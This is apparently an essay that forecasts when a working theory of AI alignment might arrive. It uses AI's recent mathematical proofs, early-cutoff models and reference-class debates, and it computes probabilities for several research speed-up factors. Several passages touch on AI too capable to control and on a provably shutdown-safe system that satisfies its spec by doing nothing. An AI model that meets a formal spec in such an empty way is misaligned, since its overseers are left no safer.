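One of the ten fits this description less obviously than the others. It concerns a party at which any two guests stand in one of k relationships, such as friends, rivals or strangers. The problem is to find the smallest number of guests that guarantees that some three all stand in the same relationship to one another. For two relationships the answer is six. The model proved that the answer grows faster than any exponential function of k. This requires showing that very large parties can exist without such a trio, and each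 of these parties is a counterexample to the claim that its number of guests is enough.

Gowers pointed out that it is surprisingly hard to define a counterexample. Ivan Vinogradov proved in 1937 that every odd number beyond a certain size N is a sum of three primes. His N could be described as refuting the claim "whatever N you choose, some larger odd number is not a sum of three primes". Nobody would call it a counterexample, because Vinogradov didn't search for N. He took an arbitrary large odd number and worked out how to write it as a sum of three primes. So a theory that models are good at counterexamples has to be about what one searches for, and it should also explain why a language model would be better at that kind of search.

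Gowers also argued that the models couldn't yet be better than people at every aspect of mathematics, because they are so much faster that they would then be producing a flood of results. That many results came eight weeks later, and only 78 of the 372 in October (21 percent) were counterexamples. In djbinder's data, counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results on the 300 most-mentioned problems, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. AI also proved the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP, which are both general statements. Gowers wrote that he expected his post would soon be interesting mainly as a record of early August.

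### What mathematics produces

The mathematician David Bessis thinks that people were wrong all along to measure mathematics by counting theorems. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) starts from William Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. Bessis's example is a paper he posted in 2006, in which he replaced the axioms of a small field called Garside theory with slightly more general ones. After that, the main theorem needed only a few pages of fairly ordinary algebra. The hard part was sensing that something like the theorem ought to be true and finding a language in which it was easy to express.

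Bessis never submitted the paper to a journal. He later used one of its definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, and that proof made his reputation. He calls his later self, who solved the conjecture, a "social parasite" of his earlier self, the much better mathematician who came up with the definitions. He says the profession gives no credit for definitions and offers the best jobs to whoever proves the hardest theorems. An AI that proves theorems could therefore wreck the profession while doing almost none of the more important half of the work, which is coming up with definitions.

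The history of computability supports Bessis, since the hard part there was defining what a procedure is. But he wrote in April, and some of the proofs since then contain ideas that people can use. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the 372 October results could do all sorts of new things with them. In November Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues published a faster way to find the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, a problem that researchers had worked on for decades. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas "entirely". They checked the argument themselves and then made it simpler and clearer, so in this case people came to understand the ideas too.

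Several mathematicians have also described the proofs as creative. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of responses to the October release, Roman Sauer writes that his favourite trick is to replace a smooth space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He found the trick in the model's solutions to two problems that he thinks "could not be farther apart". Sauer already knew the trick, however, and the model's contribution was to find other problems where it works.

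People used calculus for over a century before they had a proof that its method worked, whereas AI's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came before people understood the ideas behind it. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge tried to turn the proof into ordinary mathematical prose and got more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading user of Lean: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects people to need years to extract the ideas.

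The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede even argue, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, that this is not a proof, because a proof should give people insight. That is mostly a dispute about the word "proof". Mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and they can now drop that condition whether or not anyone understands why the hypothesis is true. In a more practical proposal, which McBurnett also quotes, Terence Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first with a proof and more for digesting it, until the result has "its right proof rather than its first proof".

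People don't yet seem to have organised a subject around a definition or theory produced by a model, as they did around entropy or Turing's machines. The closest candidates are small. The economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan regards AI's disproof in May of a conjecture by Paul Erdős as a real conceptual advance because the model introduced some new, small-scale abstractions, although it mostly combined ideas from the existing literature. The October result on primes already has at least one follow-up paper. The lack of a larger example is weak evidence that models can't produce one, because these results are only months old. Bessis's definitions took about nine years to get from his preprint into a book on the subject.

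### Could a model from 1911 discover relativity?

A model that knows the history of science can easily look inventive. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a fairly small model was given two explanations of the same observations and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the situation. In 1998, for example, astronomers found that distant exploding stars were dimmer than expected. Dust could explain this, but so could a new idea of the universe, in which its expansion is speeding up. The model chose correctly 87 percent of the time when it could see what each episode was about, but only 48 percent of the time, no better than chance, when the experimenters had renamed everything. Even with the names hidden, it always got relativity right, probably because the formula reveals the theory.

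A fairer test is to train a model only on text written before a discovery. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, suggested a cutoff of 1911 to see whether the model would arrive at general relativity as Einstein did in 1915. Telling a current model to pretend that it is 1911 doesn't reliably remove what it learned about later events, as Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments*.

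Researchers have built several models with early cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compares some of them on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Most questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25 percent.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easy science questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% |
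| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% |

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried the experiment with a model trained on text written before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve Einstein-style scientific breakthroughs?"; 张, 2026) summarises the results, drawing on a feature in *Nature*. Hla described to the model the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal in a way that nineteenth-century physics can't explain, and the thought experiment about a man in a lift that led Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but nothing further came of it. Most attempts failed, and the model mainly imitated the language of old physics books.

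This appears to be the only attempt of its kind with a reported result, and it tells us little in either direction. Hla helped the model by supplying the observations he knew would matter. Working out which ones mattered was a large part of what the physicists of 1900 had to do. He also helped by training some versions specifically to reason about such contradictions, according to the model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*. But a model that gets 37 percent on school science was too weak to invent relativity, so its failure tells us little too.

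There is too little old text to make the models much stronger easily. TypewriterLM was trained on 54 billion tokens (pieces of words), while modern models are trained on hundreds of times as many. Later knowledge also gets into the training text through library stamps, modern editors' notes and wrongly dated scans. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie could name the American president of 1936, six years after its cutoff. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, another of the GPT-1900 model cards, says the standard base model's training data includes some text from after 1900. If a stronger model came up with relativity, people would first have to rule out that its training text had described the theory.

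Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, propose Turing's 1936 paper on computability as a target, which would suit this question very well. A model whose training text stops in 1930 has Hilbert and Ackermann's question but no definition of a procedure. So far they have published only a first step, in which they showed Talkie a few short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked it to write others. Although Talkie had never read about a digital computer, it wrote some correct programs when given up to 100 attempts per problem. This shows that it can pick up a new formal language from examples, which is a long way from inventing one.

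Some researchers believe that the method can't work in principle. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, uses Einstein's diagram of discovery, which shows a leap from experience to axioms, followed by deductions from the axioms. He accepts that a language model could do the deductions, but argues that it is structurally incapable of the leap, since the data on gravity were too scarce for anyone to find Einstein's theory by spotting patterns. Since he wrote this in January, language models have turned out to be able to do the deductions, to a degree that few people expected, but hardly anyone has tested whether they can make the leap.

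Mullainathan has some evidence for his view. He and his colleagues trained an AI model on many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different law for each system, and all of them were wrong. The result may not apply to systems that prove theorems, because this model was specialised for orbits.

### Which questions of alignment theory are within reach?

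Some parts of alignment theory are already posed as problems. For instance, Wyeth and Hutter left open whether the self-predicting version of AIXI could ever fail to learn a trivial rule through its own choices, a yes-or-no question that a proof would settle. One could also ask how quickly any logical inductor can reach good beliefs with a given amount of computing, or list the properties a safe off switch should have and ask whether any assignment of utilities has all of them.

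Suppose there are 50 such questions, about as hard as the ones OpenAI chose. A single three-hour attempt at each would then get results on four or five of them. The questions may well be easier than that, since far fewer people have tried them. There is little public evidence yet on how much current models help with this kind of work, but it would be easy to find out. Anderson (2026) explains in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* that anyone can do it by giving the model a link to an open problem, perhaps with a few words of encouragement, and waiting an hour or two. Anderson, a professor at Ohio State University, means this as a warning to mathematicians that a published list of open problems is a target, but alignment theory would benefit from having its open problems targeted in this way.

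The rest of alignment theory has no formal statement to give a model to prove. When a model proves the Riemann hypothesis, people can rely on the result without reading 17 million lines, because they only need to understand what it states. The formal statement of the October theorem about primes is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so anyone with the training can compare it with the original problem. A formal version of "reliably pursue intended goals" has no accepted original to be compared with. If researchers asked for a system that provably never resists being switched off, a model could produce one that never does anything. The proof would be correct and Lean would accept it, but it would not make anyone safer.

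Errors are also harder to catch without a check. OpenAI had to withdraw three of its October proofs within days. Aaronson noted in November that none of the AI results with a complete Lean proof had needed to be retracted, while several without one had. A Lean proof can't show that a proposed definition captures what people care about. Somebody has to think about that, and few researchers work on it.

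Fast proofs could still help with definitions. Anderson describes much of mathematical research as guessing a statement, finding out why it is wrong, and adjusting the definitions until it is right. In alignment theory, somebody had to notice that a robot that reasons by proof can conclude that it should take $5 instead of $10. A model could look for such failures in every new definition on the day someone proposes it, and a researcher could go through dozens of definitions in the time one used to take. The speedup depends on how much of a researcher's time goes into proofs and refutations. If it is half, making them instant only doubles the pace.

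Research on AI itself is the best-measured example of AI helping with a whole field and not only with posed problems. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. The public can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

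The estimate covers one company, and it measures progress on well-specified tasks, where it is clear whether a model has succeeded. It doesn't measure how quickly anyone finds new concepts. Even so, a factor of two is far smaller than the speedup on famous problems in mathematics, which were solved more than 60 times as fast as before. Researchers at Anthropic have excellent models and use them constantly, but they still have to run experiments, wait for the results and decide what to try next. Alignment theory needs fewer experiments, but deciding what to try is most of the work. If AI doubles the pace at which models improve but speeds up the theory by less, the theory will be further behind when people need it, even though it will arrive sooner than it would have without AI.

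## How can the reference classes be combined into a forecast?

Assuming work on alignment theory began in 2001, the theory has a 7 percent chance of arriving within 10 years if it behaves like a famous conjecture, and a 29 percent chance under the Lindy rule. The eleven conceptual inventions took from 3 to 96 years after several people had started work. To get one number, a forecaster can pick the most suitable class, average several, or reason from the details of alignment instead. People have argued for over twenty years about which to do, mostly in connection with AI.

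### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky (2005), in a mailing-list message titled *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, wrote that nobody can take an outside view of when AI will arrive because no past situation is similar enough. The economist Robin Hanson (2005), writing under the same title, suggested looking at all the occasions on which someone predicted an event and said that nothing else was like it, then counting how many of those events happened and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what this class would show, and asked why he didn't use predictions by people whose names end in N instead. He thought the outside view had worked for Kahneman's textbook because everyone could see that the right comparison was with other curriculum teams.

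Hanson answered that even a crude outside view usually improves on the inside view, because the inside view is so often bad. He pointed out that very simple statistical models often beat expert intuition, even though the world is more complicated than the models.

Yudkowsky makes his side of the argument most clearly in a dialogue, *The Outside View’s Domain* (Yudkowsky, 2008). A character called Plato argues that life must follow death because waking follows sleep, and he dismisses every difference between the two cases as an excuse. His opponent asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns down and doesn't relight itself the next day. Neither can prove that his comparison is the right one. If they argued about what happens inside a living body, they would at least be making testable claims. The opponent admits that this kind of reasoning is also difficult, and that it supports even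 a tentative conclusion only when the evidence is very one-sided.

The term "reference class tennis" comes from *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010). Hanson had compared advanced AI with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought much faster growth, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Another blogger had compared it with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had always been wrong. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a reference class, he would pick the origin of life. He contrasted these comparisons with predicting when students will finish their essays. The students expect to finish ten days before the deadline but finish one day before it, as they did last time. The next essay is as similar to the earlier ones as they are to each other, so nobody needs to argue about which class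 to use.

Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the discussion. He wanted people to look at how reliable their concepts had been in the past, including Yudkowsky's concepts of intelligence and self-improvement.

Pessimists and optimists about alignment theory can also each choose a reference class that supports their view. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*, Wei Dai (2013) chose the history of philosophy, because the design of a safe AI would have to assume answers to many philosophical questions, and philosophers have fully solved almost none in over 2,000 years. One reader called this a selection effect, because people stop calling a problem philosophical once someone has solved it. Newton's contemporaries, for example, thought of him as a philosopher. Dai answered that the problems that left philosophy were generally ones where people could check a solution with a proof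 or an experiment, and he didn't think the problems in AI design were like that. An optimist could reply with the example of computability. "What is a procedure?" also sounded like a philosophical question, and Church and Turing answered it about four years after sustained work began.

In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) proposed that people stop using the term "outside view". He had heard them apply it to extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction, and intuition. He guessed that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class, while the rest gained credibility from experiments that had supported reference classes. He wanted people to name the method they were using, and to call a comparison with a few loosely similar cases an analogy. One reviewer thought this was too extreme, because people also misuse "truth"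 and "entropy", and it is enough to ask what someone means. Another reviewer kept the terms "outside view" and "inside view", using the first for reasoning from patterns and the second for reasoning from mechanisms.

In Kokotajlo's terms, the half-life of 100 years comes from a real reference class, but one made up of conjectures. The eleven inventions are closer to an analogy, because there are few of them and they have little in common with one another, let alone with alignment. The Lindy rule doesn't use any other cases. None of these supports a forecast about alignment nearly as well as Flyvbjerg's 172 road projects supported a forecast about another road.

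### Choosing before looking

Hanson warned in 2005 that forecasters can bias a result by leaving out cases because they know how those cases would change it. A forecaster can guard against this by writing down the rules for including and dating cases before looking at any durations. For example, the forecaster could include every theory with its own chapter in a particular history of mathematics. The start of sustained work could be the year a third person published on the theory, and the date of the working core could be the year of the first textbook by someone other than its inventor. Somebody who doesn't know what the forecast is for could then look up the dates.

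Such rules would have fixed the start dates for work on information theory and thermodynamics. The choice of those two dates can move the median for the eleven inventions from 8 years to 20. But even with rules, we can't include failures that are missing from the histories, and someone could still object to the choice of book.

In a podcast interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman said that Flyvbjerg would probably advise using several reference classes. If they roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right. Otherwise, the forecaster needs to think more.

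*Multitudinous outside views* (Manheim, 2020) shows how much forecasts from different reference classes can differ. To forecast how long Kim Jong Un will live, one could use North Korean men of his age, or his own family, in which his brother died at 46 and his grandfather at 82. A third class, dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his weapons programme, contains only Kim. Each class reflects a different model of what threatens his life. Manheim, who did very well in forecasting tournaments, recommends consulting several models, but he doesn't think that finding the right weights solves the problem. When forecasting share prices, he read the probabilities off option prices and beat people who had built models from historical data. That method only works because economists have a good theory of how share prices move.

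Nobody has a comparable theory of how long inventions take. One reader of Manheim's post still wanted to know how to weight the classes and offered $100 to anyone who worked it out by the end of the following year, but doubted that anyone would. Equal weights are arbitrary, but they make it easy to see how much each class contributes.

### A worked forecast

Suppose we estimate the chance that alignment theory reaches a working core within 10 years by giving three models equal weight. The first uses the 100-year half-life of famous conjectures. The second uses a 25-year half-life to represent short modern episodes. Nobody has measured this figure, but it is close to the 21-year median for inventions when four failures are included. The third uses the Lindy rule, counting from 2001.

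The first model gives 7 percent and the Lindy rule 29 percent, as before. The second model gives 1 − 2^(−10/25), or 24 percent, so the average of the three is 20 percent.

Now suppose that AI makes research on alignment theory ten times as fast. Ten calendar years would then contain 100 years of research at the earlier pace, so we use each model's chance of success within 100 years. Those chances are 50, 94 and 80 percent, which average 75 percent. The next table adds two smaller speed-up factors.

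| Speed-up factor | Half-life 100 years | Half-life 25 years | Lindy, from 2001 | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 24% | 29% | 20% |
| 2 | 13% | 43% | 44% | 33% |
| 5 | 29% | 75% | 67% | 57% |
| 10 | 50% | 94% | 80% | 75% |

Equal weights ignore the evidence from the past 25 years. If the half-life is 25 years, there was a 50 percent chance of getting this far without a theory. If it is 100 years, the chance was 2^(−25/100), or 84 percent. Someone who gave the two half-lives equal weight in 2001 should therefore now give the longer one

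0.84/(0.84 + 0.50) = 63 percent

and the shorter one 37 percent. With these weights, the two half-lives together give a 13 percent chance of a theory within 10 years, compared with 15 percent before. Counting from Wiener's article in 1960 would raise the weight on the longer half-life to 80 percent.

The Lindy figure doesn't need this correction because the rule already accounts for the years without success. One can derive it by starting with every hazard rate equally plausible and then reweighting them all for those years, as we did with two rates. If the Lindy rule keeps its third of the total weight, the correction lowers the combined forecast only from 20 to 18 percent.

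All of these figures assume that a general theory of alignment exists. If a forecaster sees a 20 percent chance that none does, the uncorrected mixture's probability falls from 20 to 16 percent without a speed-up, and from 75 to 60 percent with a tenfold speed-up.

People may also not need a theory, if incremental engineering is enough. That would reduce the harm of not having a theory, but wouldn't affect when one arrives. Suppose there is an even chance that safety requires a theory, whether or not one exists. Then the chance that people will need a theory in 10 years and not have one is 42 percent (half of 84 percent) without a speed-up, and 20 percent with a tenfold speed-up. Both figures include a 10 percent chance that a theory is necessary but impossible. In that case, more research would help only by showing people that they shouldn't build the system.

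### How much the speed-up matters

Shortening the half-life from 100 years to 25 has the same effect as a fourfold speed-up, so a tenfold speed-up changes the forecast more than the choice between these two half-lives does. A tenfold speed-up raises the mixture by 55 percentage points, while the three models are only 22 points apart without a speed-up.

The choice of class matters more when the factor is smaller. A factor of two, METR's estimate for progress at Anthropic, raises the mixture's probability by only 13 percentage points. The factor was more than 60 on famous math problems, which would give a 98 percent chance of a theory within 10 years even with the longer half-life. Most of the disagreement about the forecast could therefore be about whether inventing a theory is more like the work at an AI company or more like proving theorems.

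The three models also don't cover every reasonable view. In Davidson's formula, a forecaster who thinks a new project has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of success in its first year gets a 1 percent chance of success over the next 10 years, or 9 percent with a speed-up factor of ten.

No past episode had AI doing the research, so the speed-up factor has to come mostly from the inside view. It therefore matters how well experts predict progress in their own fields.

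### Experts' own forecasts

Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking moonshine. Within weeks Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction, and Enrico Fermi's team produced one in 1942.

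People repeat these stories because the experts were so wrong, and they could as easily collect stories of experts who were wrong in the other direction. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997, and the theorem took even longer. The anecdotes show that experts can be wrong by decades in either direction, but not how often they are.

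Bets and published forecasts are better evidence, because people record them before they know the outcome. In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet that by 2030 AI wouldn't be able to write papers on its own as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to human experts'. He offered odds of three to one, which made sense only if he was at least 75 percent sure of winning. In February 2026 he wrote that he expected to lose, in an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He conceded in August, less than 18 months after making the bet, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. No AI paper had yet met the standard, but he expected one very soon.

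Litt told Be Giant that he had wrongly expected models to do mathematics in a more human way, so that a model good enough to write one excellent paper could write any other. Models turned out to lack many of a mathematician's skills but to make up for them with superhuman abilities elsewhere. He had also misjudged the speed-up. In an interview with Epoch AI before he conceded, he doubted that better literature search was making mathematicians more than a percent or two more productive, and said that if AI progress stopped there, he would expect productivity to keep growing about as it had before.

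The Riemann hypothesis lets us compare forecasts by people who knew the details with rules that ignore them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that as late as July 2026, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expected a solution in the 2040s, and that just before the proof came out in November, they expected one in 2035. He adds that many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date, so they may have expected it somewhat sooner. With a constant hazard rate, an even chance by 2035 means a chance of 7 or 8 percent in the first year. For a problem posed in 1859, the Lindy rule gives 0.6 percent, and a half-life of 100 years gives 0.7 percent. The forecasters expected the proof far too late, but they gave a proof within a year about ten times as much probability as the two rules did.

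The AI model Claude forecast the same problem no better than the rules did. Its forecast was a 0.05 percent chance of a solution within a 40-day window, with a warning that anything above 0.5 percent would be badly miscalibrated. The Lindy rule gives 0.07 percent for 40 days.

The rules failed on more than this one problem, which people discuss because the result was surprising. AI solved 32 of the 100 most-mentioned problems in the same six months. The rules failed because they assumed research would continue at its old pace. Forecasters can also overreact to such news. Mowshowitz quotes a report that prediction-market odds of someone resolving P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 percent to over 50 percent in about a week. He thought the jump was too big, although 5 percent had been too low.

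Litt was too pessimistic about AI's ability to prove things. People who expect alignment theory to take decades may be too pessimistic as well, especially if they think it needs another Newton, because they may be assuming, as Litt did, that AI has to get there the way a person would. But alignment theory mostly requires building theories and identifying the right questions, and *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), an interview from September, describes models that still struggle with both. No one has yet lost a well-known bet about AI's ability to do that part of mathematics.

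### Will the theory arrive before the AI?

Planners need to know whether alignment theory will arrive before AI that is too capable to control without it. Forecasts for such AI range from a few years to several decades. The next table gives the chance, under the equal mixture, that the theory arrives first, assuming that such a theory exists and that the AI's arrival date is known.

| Very capable AI arrives in | No speed-up | Speed-up factor 2 | Speed-up factor 10 |
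|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7% | 13% | 43% |
| 10 years | 20% | 33% | 75% |
| 30 years | 43% | 62% | 93% |

The table probably overstates how much a speed-up helps, because AI that speeds up work on alignment theory will also speed up the development of more capable AI. Suppose the more capable AI is 30 years away at the old pace, which gives the theory a 43 percent chance of arriving first. If alignment theory and the rest of AI research both become ten times as fast, the more capable AI arrives in 3 years and the chance is still 43 percent. The chance rises only if alignment theory speeds up more than the rest of AI research does. If the theory speeds up by a factor of twenty and the rest by a factor of ten, the chance is 62 percent.

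One participant in the discussion of Dai's post judged interventions by this ratio. They would tentatively welcome one that brought serious safety work forward twice as much as it brought AI forward, and would consider ten times as much a clear win.

Researchers also have to find the theory early enough for engineers to use it. If engineers need two years to apply it and AI arrives in three, researchers have only one year to find it. The chance that they find it in time then falls from 7 to 2 percent without a speed-up, and from 43 to 20 percent with a tenfold speed-up.

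The range is wide, but a planner can still use it. If very capable AI is three years away, a company can't responsibly build it assuming a theory will be ready, since the chance of having one by then is below 50% in every column. The company needs to either make the system safe without a theory or wait. Waiting until year ten instead of year three raises the chance of having a theory by 13 percentage points without a speed-up and by 32 with a tenfold speed-up, so a delay helps more if research is moving quickly.

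Even a 7 percent chance can justify much more work on the theory, because so few people work on it now. If doubling the number of researchers doubled progress, the chance would rise to 13 percent. Soares would expect a much smaller gain, since he doubts that extra researchers speed up this kind of work. A planner who agrees with him should put more money into gaining more time for the research.
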